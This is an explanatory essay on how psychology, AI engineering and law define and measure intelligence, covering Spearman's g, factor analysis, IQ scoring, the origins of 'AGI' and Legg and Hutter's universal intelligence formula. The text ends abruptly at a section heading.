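# Definitions of intelligence in psychology, engineering and AI regulation, and the search for a common measure

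## What a definition of intelligence is for

In everyday use, intelligence means the capacity to think, reason, understand and learn from experience. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence* (Urbina and Dillon, 2024) starts from this meaning and adds that intelligence is a hypothetical concept, which people use to explain why some behaviour succeeds better than other behaviour. Psychologists have measured it with tests since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful one in France. In 1955 four American researchers named a new field artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives companies duties if their software counts as an "AI system", so its drafters had to define that term.

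Psychologists, engineers and lawmakers still mean different things by "intelligence", in large part because they want to use a definition for different purposes.

### Three purposes

Psychologists mostly want to compare people. A school wants to know which pupils need help, and an army wants to sort its recruits. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, treat comparison as the primary purpose of a psychological test. They conclude that everyone must get the same instructions, procedure and scoring, because otherwise the comparison is unfair. A 1995 statement by the American Psychological Association, reproduced in *Intelligence as a Developing Function* (2017), likewise starts with the observation that individuals differ in how well they understand complex ideas, adapt, learn and reason. It describes concepts of intelligence as attempts to put those differences in order. Even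 an IQ score shows only where a person stands relative to some larger group, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*. They thought this a poor basis for judging machines, since one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and every advance in technology changes the comparison group.

Engineers need a definition of intelligence that gives them a goal and a way to check whether this year's system is closer to it than last year's. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that without a clear framework, people make subjective claims and nobody can track progress. They propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, and they consider only what a system can accomplish, not how. The list needs to be good enough to build tests on, and they do not present it as the definitive account of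 cognition.

Lawmakers use a definition to settle who must obey a rule. A company has to know whether the rule applies before it sells a product, and a court has to be able to decide this afterwards. A legal definition therefore sorts products into covered and not covered, and it need not rank them. The wording can be so broad that it gives a spreadsheet maker duties nobody meant to impose, or so narrow that it leaves out a dangerous product.

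An engineer, a psychologist and a lawyer could all correctly reach different judgements of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The engineer would call it a clear success, because its builders wanted it to win at chess and its results against strong opponents showed that it could. The psychologist has less evidence to work with. Strong chess in a person might be a sign of wider ability, which unfamiliar puzzles could test, but Deep Blue could not attempt the puzzles. Legg and Hutter add that chess can largely be reduced to brute-force search, which means working through enormous numbers of possible moves, so a result that would reveal something about a human mind may reveal little about a machine. The lawyer would hardly care how well Deep Blue played, and would ask whether the wording of a statute covers a program built in this way, who supplied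 it and what the buyer uses it for. A mediocre program that sorts job applications could easily matter more to a legislator than a champion chess program.

### What the experts answered

Even among psychologists, who share a purpose, agreement on wording has been scarce. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which fourteen leading investigators gave their views. Their definitions included these:

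- Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking.
- S. S. Colvin equated it with the capacity to learn.
- Rudolf Pintner thought of it as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations.
- Edward Thorndike defined intellect as the power of good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact".
- L. L. Thurstone defined it as the capacity to hold back an instinctive response while it is still unfinished, and to change it by imagining something other than what is in front of one.
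- Herbert Woodrow, as *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (2021) records, called it the capacity to acquire capacity.

Some of these differences affected which tests seemed suitable. Colvin objected to defining intelligence by new problems, because many tests in use contained hardly any. A vocabulary test, for example, calls for little ingenuity. It shows what someone has already learned, and the tester infers from that how well they learn. This inference is sound only if everyone tested had the same opportunity to learn the words. Under Pintner's definition, a vocabulary test seems less suitable, because recalling a word requires little adjustment to a new situation.

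Thorndike explained the trouble by arguing that definitions and distinctions "are pragmatic". People who sort human behaviour into what is mainly intellect and what is mainly character, skill or temperament will agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but they may seldom agree if they try to make the division absolute.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen experts and, as Gignac and Szodorai put it, received two dozen different definitions. The editors needed fifty-five categories to classify them. Some contributors started from biology and the nervous system, others from motivation and goals. Anne Anastasi regarded intelligence as a quality of behaviour rather than of the individual. Urbina and Dillon compared the two surveys and suspect that expert views had moved further apart in the intervening sixty-five years.

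Counting definitions probably makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because twenty-four people asked to define anything in their own words will give twenty-four wordings. In *Applied Intelligence*, Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko find two ideas in several of the 1921 answers, learning from experience and adapting to the environment. Adaptation was again a major point of agreement in 1986. Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, saw "a fair degree of consensus" among psychologists when they surveyed the field. Part of their evidence was an editorial, republished in 1997, in which fifty-two professors described intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly and from experience. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* (2022) reports widespread though not unanimous agreement with that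 wording. Gignac and Szodorai object that the editorial's description lists examples of intelligence without giving the concept that unites them. By 2024 Sternberg had come to call the search for the right definition futile, according to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024).

### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists went on testing all the same, and the terms they developed for judging a test turn up throughout the debate about machines.

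Intelligence is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour or test performance. Anxiety is also a construct, inferred from signs such as sweating or avoiding a phone call. According to Gignac and Szodorai, the natural sciences have constructs too, such as energy in physics, and artificial intelligence is a "computational" construct that people infer from a machine's output.

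To measure a construct, you need an operational definition, which specifies the procedure for measuring it. Sternberg and colleagues describe a classroom exercise in which students have to define love. Most of them offer something like "a feeling you have for someone else". Eventually a student suggests counting how many times a day you think about the person, which is an operational definition. It leaves out much of what love is, but two people who apply it will get the same sort of answer. Chess players do the same when they define playing strength as a rating calculated from results against other rated players.

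The best-known operational definition of intelligence comes from the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring, who proposed in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Sternberg and colleagues call this circular. The tests' designers were trying to measure something they already had in mind, not define it. Sternberg and colleagues also think the definition blocks progress. If psychologists judge each new test by how closely its scores match those of the old ones, a test that measures something new will look like a bad test. Terman had warned against this in the 1921 symposium. Boring also used the phrase more modestly in his article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. Psychologists of the time reported that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which made it sound as if the mind stopped growing at that age. Boring firmly rejected that idea, and accepted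 the claim only for the limited thing the tests measured.

Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the measurement. If a person scores 100 on Monday and 130 on Thursday, the test is unreliable, whatever it was meant to measure. Longer tests are more reliable because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. A single good run from an AI system is weak evidence of its ability because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the same system can produce wildly different results when given the same task several times, especially on complex tasks with many steps.

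Validity is the degree to which one can justifiably interpret a test score as a measure of the attribute the test is named after. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, measuring a person's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same figure every time, but that figure is almost useless as a measure of how well the person reasons.

Establishing validity is harder than defining it, because the tester needs something to check the scores against. Thurstone insisted in 1921 that nobody should call a test good without saying what it is good for. Suppose the Army Alpha, the written test that the US Army gave its recruits, predicts success at some task, and a new test correlates highly with the Army Alpha. The new test may still not predict success at that task, so testers have to check it directly. Terman agreed that testers needed outside criteria but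 feared they would use them carelessly. He thought it was a mistake to condemn an intelligence test because it fails to predict who will do well as a mill hand or a streetcar driver. Thorndike judged a score by how accurately it predicted performance on other intellectual tasks, and expected that accuracy to vary with the task. He thought a twelve-year-old's score would predict book-learning rather accurately, work with machines or crops less accurately, and dealings with people perhaps less accurately still.

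Engineers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for chess programs might have a thousand positions, each with a known best move, and give one point for each move found. Questions of reliability and validity apply to benchmarks too. If a program was trained on the positions and their solutions, a high score may show only that it has stored the answers. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason.

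### The Dartmouth formula

The most common definition of artificial intelligence is the ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence. It doesn't specify a test. The idea goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name. It proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 working on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They did not define intelligence. If the conjecture held, the research would produce the precise descriptions.

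Later writers turned that ambition into a definition, which Gignac and Szodorai object is circular. Suppose an official has to decide whether a translation program is AI. Under the definition, the official must ask whether a person needs intelligence to translate. Answering that requires an account of human intelligence, which the definition doesn't supply. The official could borrow one from psychology, but would have to choose among dozens. If the official instead defined intelligence as whatever people use for tasks such as translation, the reasoning would be circular.

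The word "require" causes a separate difficulty. A person needs some intelligence to multiply two long numbers mentally, but a pocket calculator can do it without any. Legg and Hutter observe that people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that both are now trivial for machines. McCarthy and colleagues had met a related difficulty in 1955. A machine that can check answers to a problem can solve it by trying every possible answer in order. They wanted to exclude that method as inefficient, but saw that they would first need a criterion of efficiency, for which they had only partial results.

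Gignac and Szodorai suggest that the formula is better understood as a goal of AI than as a definition of it. It works as a goal because researchers can choose what to attempt next from a list of things that only people can do. It is much less useful to someone who has to rank two systems or tell a company whether a law applies to it.

### Where the term "AGI" came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with broad abilities at about the human level, but the term has no agreed definition. Two people coined it separately. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he warned that automated weapons production could set off a new arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any operation "where a human intelligence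 would otherwise be needed". That last condition resembles the Dartmouth formula, and it suited a paper on security because military planners care mainly about whether a machine can take over the work.

Shane Legg came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin, had asked friends for a title. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* puts the date at "2002 or so". The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, and it implied that existing programs were weak, which did not fit Deep Blue. The book described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, able to solve varied problems and to learn to solve ones they did not know about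 when they were created. Unlike Gubrud's definition, the book's mentions self-understanding and does not mention replacing people at work.

Goertzel liked that the name "artificial general intelligence" echoed g, the general factor that psychologists extract from test scores, but he had doubts about every word of it. He thought that no real system would ever be completely general and that nobody had a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" meant. Burnell and colleagues find that people now use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that its meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it.

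## How psychology defines intelligence through test scores

Psychologists have rarely agreed on how to word a definition of intelligence, but most accept that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and many base their idea of intelligence on it. The pattern is the source of the g that Goertzel had in mind.

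The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Earlier researchers had compared laboratory tests with school performance and reached contradictory conclusions. Spearman thought some of the contradictions arose because researchers had mixed children of very different ages. He collected preparatory school pupils' rankings in four groups of school subjects and in music, and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. The table shows the correlation between each pair of measures, where 1 would mean that pupils' standings on the two matched exactly and 0 would mean no link. "English" covers all lessons taught in English, such as history and geography.

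| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they follow a regular order. Pitch and music, for example, both correlate most with Classics, then with French, then with English. Music correlates more with Classics than with pitch, although most writers of the time thought a fine ear for pitch was central to musical talent.

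Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open what that function was.

### The one-factor model

Factor analysis is the statistical method that grew out of this idea. It starts from a table of correlations and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for them. The simplest version has one factor, g, and splits each person's score on a test into two parts:

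score = loading × g + a part specific to that test

A test's specific part covers luck and any skill that only that test requires. Its loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts of different tests are uncorrelated, two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a puzzle test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. The correlations will be:

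- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and memory: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- puzzles and memory: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A psychologist has to work in the other direction, because only the correlations are observable. To recover the loading of the vocabulary test, multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the one that doesn't. The loadings of the other two tests cancel out, which leaves the vocabulary loading squared:

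√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

g accounts for a share of the differences in people's scores on each test (the variance) equal to the square of that test's loading. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average.

With only three tests, some set of loadings will nearly always fit, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model. If the fourth test's loading is 0.5, it should correlate 0.30 with the memory test. If the observed correlation is 0.55, the two tests must share something besides g, perhaps because both require people to remember lists.

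Spearman's own table comes close to passing this kind of check. The formula gives Classics a loading of 0.98 when the other two measures are French and English, and 0.93 when they are mathematics and music. With pitch and music it gives an impossible correlation of 1.02, but some of these figures come from only 22 children. Spearman also found a clear exception in two Latin exercises, which had something in common that two French exercises did not fully share. Very similar tasks could therefore overlap in ways that one general factor did not explain.

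### The hierarchy of abilities

Later research made that exception a standard part of the model. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who had denied finding a general factor. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that Carroll found positive correlations among the tests in every study, and that tests with similar content correlated more strongly with each other than with the rest.

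The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges these results in three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as word knowledge, memory span and working out a rule from examples. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so the model places g at the top. Someone may do well on a vocabulary test because they do well on mental tests generally, are good with verbal material, know a lot of words, or had a good day.

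The distinctions between the broad abilities are real, because some of the abilities change differently with age. Vocabulary and general knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence, stay fairly stable from young adulthood into old age. Average scores for abstract reasoning, speed and memory start to fall in young or middle adulthood, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

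CHC theory describes how test scores vary together across people. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, object to calling it a psychological theory because it doesn't describe what happens in someone's head while they solve a problem.

### How a raw score becomes an IQ

An IQ score condenses a set of test results into one number. The test's publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people in each age group. The tester then compares a new person's raw score with the scores of people of the same age:

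IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average for the age group) / standard deviation for the age group

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If someone gets 46 points, and people of the same age average 40 with a standard deviation of 6, that person's IQ is 115. If an older group averages 34 points with the same spread, someone in that group who gets 46 points has an IQ of 130. About 3 per cent of Americans score above 130.

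The comparison sample also goes out of date. James Flynn found that test scores rose from generation to generation through the middle of the twentieth century, for reasons that remain unclear, so a performance that was average for one generation would be below average for a later one. Flynn did not think this made the tests worse at comparing people of the same generation.

An IQ score from a varied set of tests is a reasonable estimate of the general factor, g, because the influences specific to each test tend to cancel out in the total. Deary and colleagues prefer to extract g directly from a diverse set of tests when researchers have the data to do so.

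### The definition that fifty-two experts signed

The editorial that fifty-two professors endorsed calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" before it lists particular abilities. It adds that intelligence is more than book learning or test-taking skill, and shows in how well people "catch on" to things and work out what to do. According to the editorial, intelligence tests measure this capability well, and they all measure the same one, whether they use words, numbers or shapes.

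The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* during the public argument over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and social outcomes, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed the statement that December. According to its 1997 reprint, she invited 131 academics to sign the text but did not let them revise it. By the deadline, 100 had replied, of whom 52 signed and 48 declined. Of those who declined, only 7 said the statement did not represent the mainstream, and 11 said they did not know enough to judge. Four rejected the idea of general intelligence itself. Others agreed with most of the statement but disliked the format or feared for their funding.

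This is good evidence that the definition had wide support among specialists, though weaker than a survey would provide. Gottfredson chose whom to invite, partly from the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence*. The statement also had twenty-five points, some of them on the much more contentious subject of ethnic group differences, so people who signed or refused were not judging the definition alone.

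### The evidence for g

Results since 1904 have supported Spearman's basic finding. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Carroll's general factor accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more, and Conway and colleagues give a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent. The pattern also appears outside Western countries. Warne and Burningham looked for data from places where they thought a general factor was least likely to appear, and found one in 94 of 97 data sets from 31 countries, according to Utah Valley University.

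Deary and colleagues point out that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould was wrong to argue in *The Mismeasure of Man* that the statistical method was bound to produce g. Factor analysis can extract a largest factor from any set of scores, but it does not make the correlations between them positive, and with ten unrelated tests the largest factor would account for only about a tenth of the variance.

The g calculated from one test battery is much the same as the g calculated from another, as long as both batteries are varied. In 2004 Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues gave one group of people three separate batteries, calculated g from each, and found that the three versions correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the check with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which were a hard test of the theory because they leaned towards perception and dexterity and had few verbal tests.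 Nearly all the versions of g correlated at 0.95 or more. The exceptions involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern puzzles, and the lowest correlation was 0.77. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013) also found strong correlations among the general factors of six tests for children and adolescents.

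The scores also predict school examination results. Deary, Strand and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from age 11 to their national examinations at 16. General intelligence (g) at 11 correlated 0.81 with overall examination performance. It accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variance in mathematics results and 48 per cent in English, but only 18.1 per cent in art and design. Girls had no advantage in g but got better examination results, so something other than g also contributed.

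How well g predicts performance at work is more disputed. For decades psychologists cited a correlation of about 0.5. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, and if they hired mostly high scorers, the narrow range of scores makes the correlation look too low. Researchers therefore correct it upwards. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe flaws in how earlier reviews made this correction and give a revised estimate of 0.31. Other specialists reject the revision and defend a higher figure. A correlation of 0.31 would still be useful to an employer choosing among many applicants, but it leaves about 90 per cent of the variance in job performance unexplained. The correlation tends to be higher in more complex jobs.

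People who score 15 IQ points higher in childhood have a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of various illnesses, and of death, over the following decades. The correlation with mortality is only about 0.15 to 0.2, which is weak for predicting any individual's outcome but consistent across very large samples.

### A statistic or a cause

Even if all this evidence is correct, it leaves open whether g causes test scores or only summarizes them. g could be like the temperature of a room, which makes all the thermometers in it rise together. Or it could be like a consumer price index, which statisticians calculate from the prices of bread, rent and fuel, and which doesn't cause those prices to rise.

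Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity in the scores, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g would be a single capacity that makes the scores correlate. Spearman later suggested that this capacity was a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed or the efficiency of nerve cells.

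Some evidence favours a common cause. In a study that Gignac and Szodorai describe, 101 people took nine cognitive tests on 100 occasions over six months. Each person's working memory and memory for events tended to rise and fall together, although the links were weaker than those found when comparing different people. However, the nine tests covered too few abilities to measure g properly. Genetic research also supports a common cause. In one analysis of seven tests, a general genetic factor explained on average 58 per cent of the genetic variance, though the figure for individual tests ranged from 9 to 95 per cent. A gene could also affect several tests by acting on one process they share rather than on a general ability. Deary and colleagues, who firmly defend g as a finding, say its meaning is not known.

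### Explaining the correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, challenged Spearman's interpretation in 1916. Thomson supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests would correlate because their samples overlap.

A small calculation shows how well this works. Suppose there are 100 bonds that all count equally. The vocabulary test uses 64 of them, the puzzle test 49 and the memory test 36, all picked at random. Vocabulary and puzzles will then share about 31 bonds (0.64 × 49 = 31.36). Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

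31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 31.36 / 56 = 0.56

The other two pairs have correlations of 0.48 and 0.42. These are the same correlations that the one-factor model produced, and a factor analysis would find a g in them even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

Thomson's critics replied that he never said what the bonds were in psychological terms. His model also couldn't explain why tests cluster into broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability. Spearman's view prevailed for most of the century. More recently, Bartholomew and colleagues showed with simulations that either account can produce the positive manifold, so researchers can't tell from the correlations alone which is right.

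Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. On this view, separate abilities help one another to develop. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation in arithmetic. After some years the abilities correlate, and g is an index of how well the whole system has developed. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, reply that mutualism doesn't account for the hierarchy. Fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, and often indistinguishable from it, but among individual tests, vocabulary and general knowledge tend to have the highest loadings. Sarraf and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of g, one a cause and the other a summary, though they describe the statistical signal for part of this proposal as weak.

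In 2016, Kovacs and Conway published process overlap theory, which adds the psychological detail that Thomson's idea lacked. They argue that a test question usually requires some specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and general attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Many tests share the attention processes, but no single process is necessary for every question.

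In the theory's formula for the chance of a right answer, a strong process can make up for a weak one only within the same domain. The person has to pass each domain's part of the question, so the probabilities for the domains are multiplied. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50 per cent chance of managing the attention part will solve it 45 per cent of the time. Weak attention therefore limits performance on many tests and makes their scores correlate. Because tests rely on attention to different extents, the theory can also account for broad abilities.

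The theory's main gap is in the attention processes. Conway and colleagues concede that the theory did not explain how these processes work, and that common laboratory tests of attention are not reliable enough to measure differences between people well.

A school that only wants to predict exam results can use the scores without settling what g is. The question matters more to a neuroscientist looking for g in the brain, because if Thomson, van der Maas or Kovacs and Conway are right, no single thing in the brain corresponds to it.

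### Gardner and Sternberg

Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg have a different complaint, that intelligence tests sample too narrow a range of abilities. In 1983 Gardner argued for several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence as well as the verbal and logical abilities that tests usually cover. Gottfredson's statement accepts that special talents and personality traits matter, sometimes greatly, and says that "some scholars choose to refer to" them as intelligences. But it holds that they are useful across a narrower range of tasks than general intelligence.

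That dispute is partly about a word, but whether the abilities are separate is an empirical question. Spearman's earlier results on music gave a mixed answer. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that general intelligence accounted for about half of the differences in musical talent in that school.

Sternberg argued in 1985 that the tests put too much weight on analytical reasoning and too little on creative and practical ability. The fifty-two signatories agreed with him about creativity, saying that the tests were never meant to measure it. They disagreed with him about practical ability, because IQ predicts performance in ordinary jobs as well as in school. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* gives some support to both sides. Tests with high g loadings are generally better predictors of school and work performance, but what remains in the scores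 after researchers remove g also predicts performance.

### Why a single machine has no g

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the strongest advocates of g, thought it was wrong to regard g as a psychological process. Researchers can study a process such as forgetting in one person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did when he made basic discoveries about memory with himself as the only subject. Nobody can find g by studying one person, because g summarizes how people differ. Gignac and Szodorai report that Jensen called it a "distillate" of what those differences have in common across mental tests.

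The same is true of machines. Suppose an AI system scores 90 per cent on a mathematics test, 85 on a law test and 70 on a test of spatial puzzles. These results show what the system can do, but calculating correlations between the tests requires scores from many systems. The systems must also differ, since identical copies would all get the same scores. Researchers have calculated these correlations for language models.

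The word "general" therefore means something different in psychology than in most discussions of AGI. As Krakauer points out, general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. If every machine in a population could do a thousand different tasks, but skill at one task was unrelated to skill at any other, the population would have no g, however capable the machines were. A population that could do only three simple tasks would have a very strong g if the machines that were better at one task were always better at the other two.

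## Intelligence as achieving goals in all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that, unlike g, would score a single machine by itself, and that would work equally well for a person, a dog or a fly. They called what it measures universal intelligence.

### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence. They compared six expert definitions in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and worked from ten a year later. The ten included Pintner's adaptation to new situations, Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" and David Wechsler's ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

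In all of these definitions, a person deals with something outside themselves, which Legg and Hutter call the environment. The definitions also mention succeeding or profiting, which implies that the person has a goal. Their emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the person doesn't fully know the environment in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

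The ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked ones that seemed to them to share a perspective. Other definitions fit less easily. The fifty-two professors listed abilities such as reasoning and planning, whereas Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and leave open which ones an agent needs. They thought Terman's "abstract thinking" left the problem unsolved, because abstract thinking would itself need a definition. They also asked whether V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition of intelligence, as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, would make a library intelligent.

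### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter expressed the sentence mathematically using a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and each of the other guesses is right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

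The agent needs a reward to find out what the goal is. A tester can explain a task to a person but not to a dog, and can't assume that a machine understands language. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that goal. With rewards, the agent always tries to collect as much as it can, but what earns a reward can differ between environments, much as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog many tricks.

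When rewards are added up, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to fix how much early rewards count relative to later ones, so they admitted only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The relative weight of early and late rewards is then part of each environment.

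### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate and that stays within this limit on reward, including ones with chance events such as coin tosses. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones.

The definition gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already rely on this principle. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, but gives 58 for the fifth. Someone who answers 58 gets no mark, even though their rule fits the numbers given. Under this weighting, an agent gains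 on average by expecting simple patterns.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise by measuring the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. An environment's complexity is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

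The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all the environments that Legg and Hutter admit.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there, from 0 to 1.
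- Σ means that you add up the results for all the environments.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Agent B scores 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1 + 1/256 × 1, or about 0.16. A scores higher, although it fails completely in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment is weighted so heavily.

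With the full set of environments, the formula ranks simple agents much as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

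A very basic learning program, which only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, would score higher than Deep Blue on this measure. A program that also remembers the previous round would do better still, for example in an environment that rewards the agent only for alternating between two actions. Planning ahead also helps in another of the paper's environments, where the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for none. Sliding down in the next round earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that round, but only a program that plans two rounds ahead will deliberately climb.

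AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would rank, but they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

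### The case for the definition

Unlike an IQ score or the Dartmouth formula, universal intelligence does not refer to people. An agent's score does not depend on what other agents can do, so a researcher could compare programs written years or centuries apart on one continuous scale.

The definition also applies to anything that can exchange information with an environment, because it ignores what happens inside the agent. In the Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes this test by looking up stored answers in a gigantic table. Many people feel that such a machine would not really be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not care how it worked if it succeeded across a huge range of environments. They argue similarly that understanding and consciousness matter in practice only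 if they improve performance in some environment, in which case the score already reflects them.

People who would not call this quantity "intelligence" may still want to know its value. A machine with a very high score would do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, which would make it extremely useful. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a rival approach, the definition is important because it showed that an abstract measure of intelligence is possible in principle.

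### Nobody can compute the score

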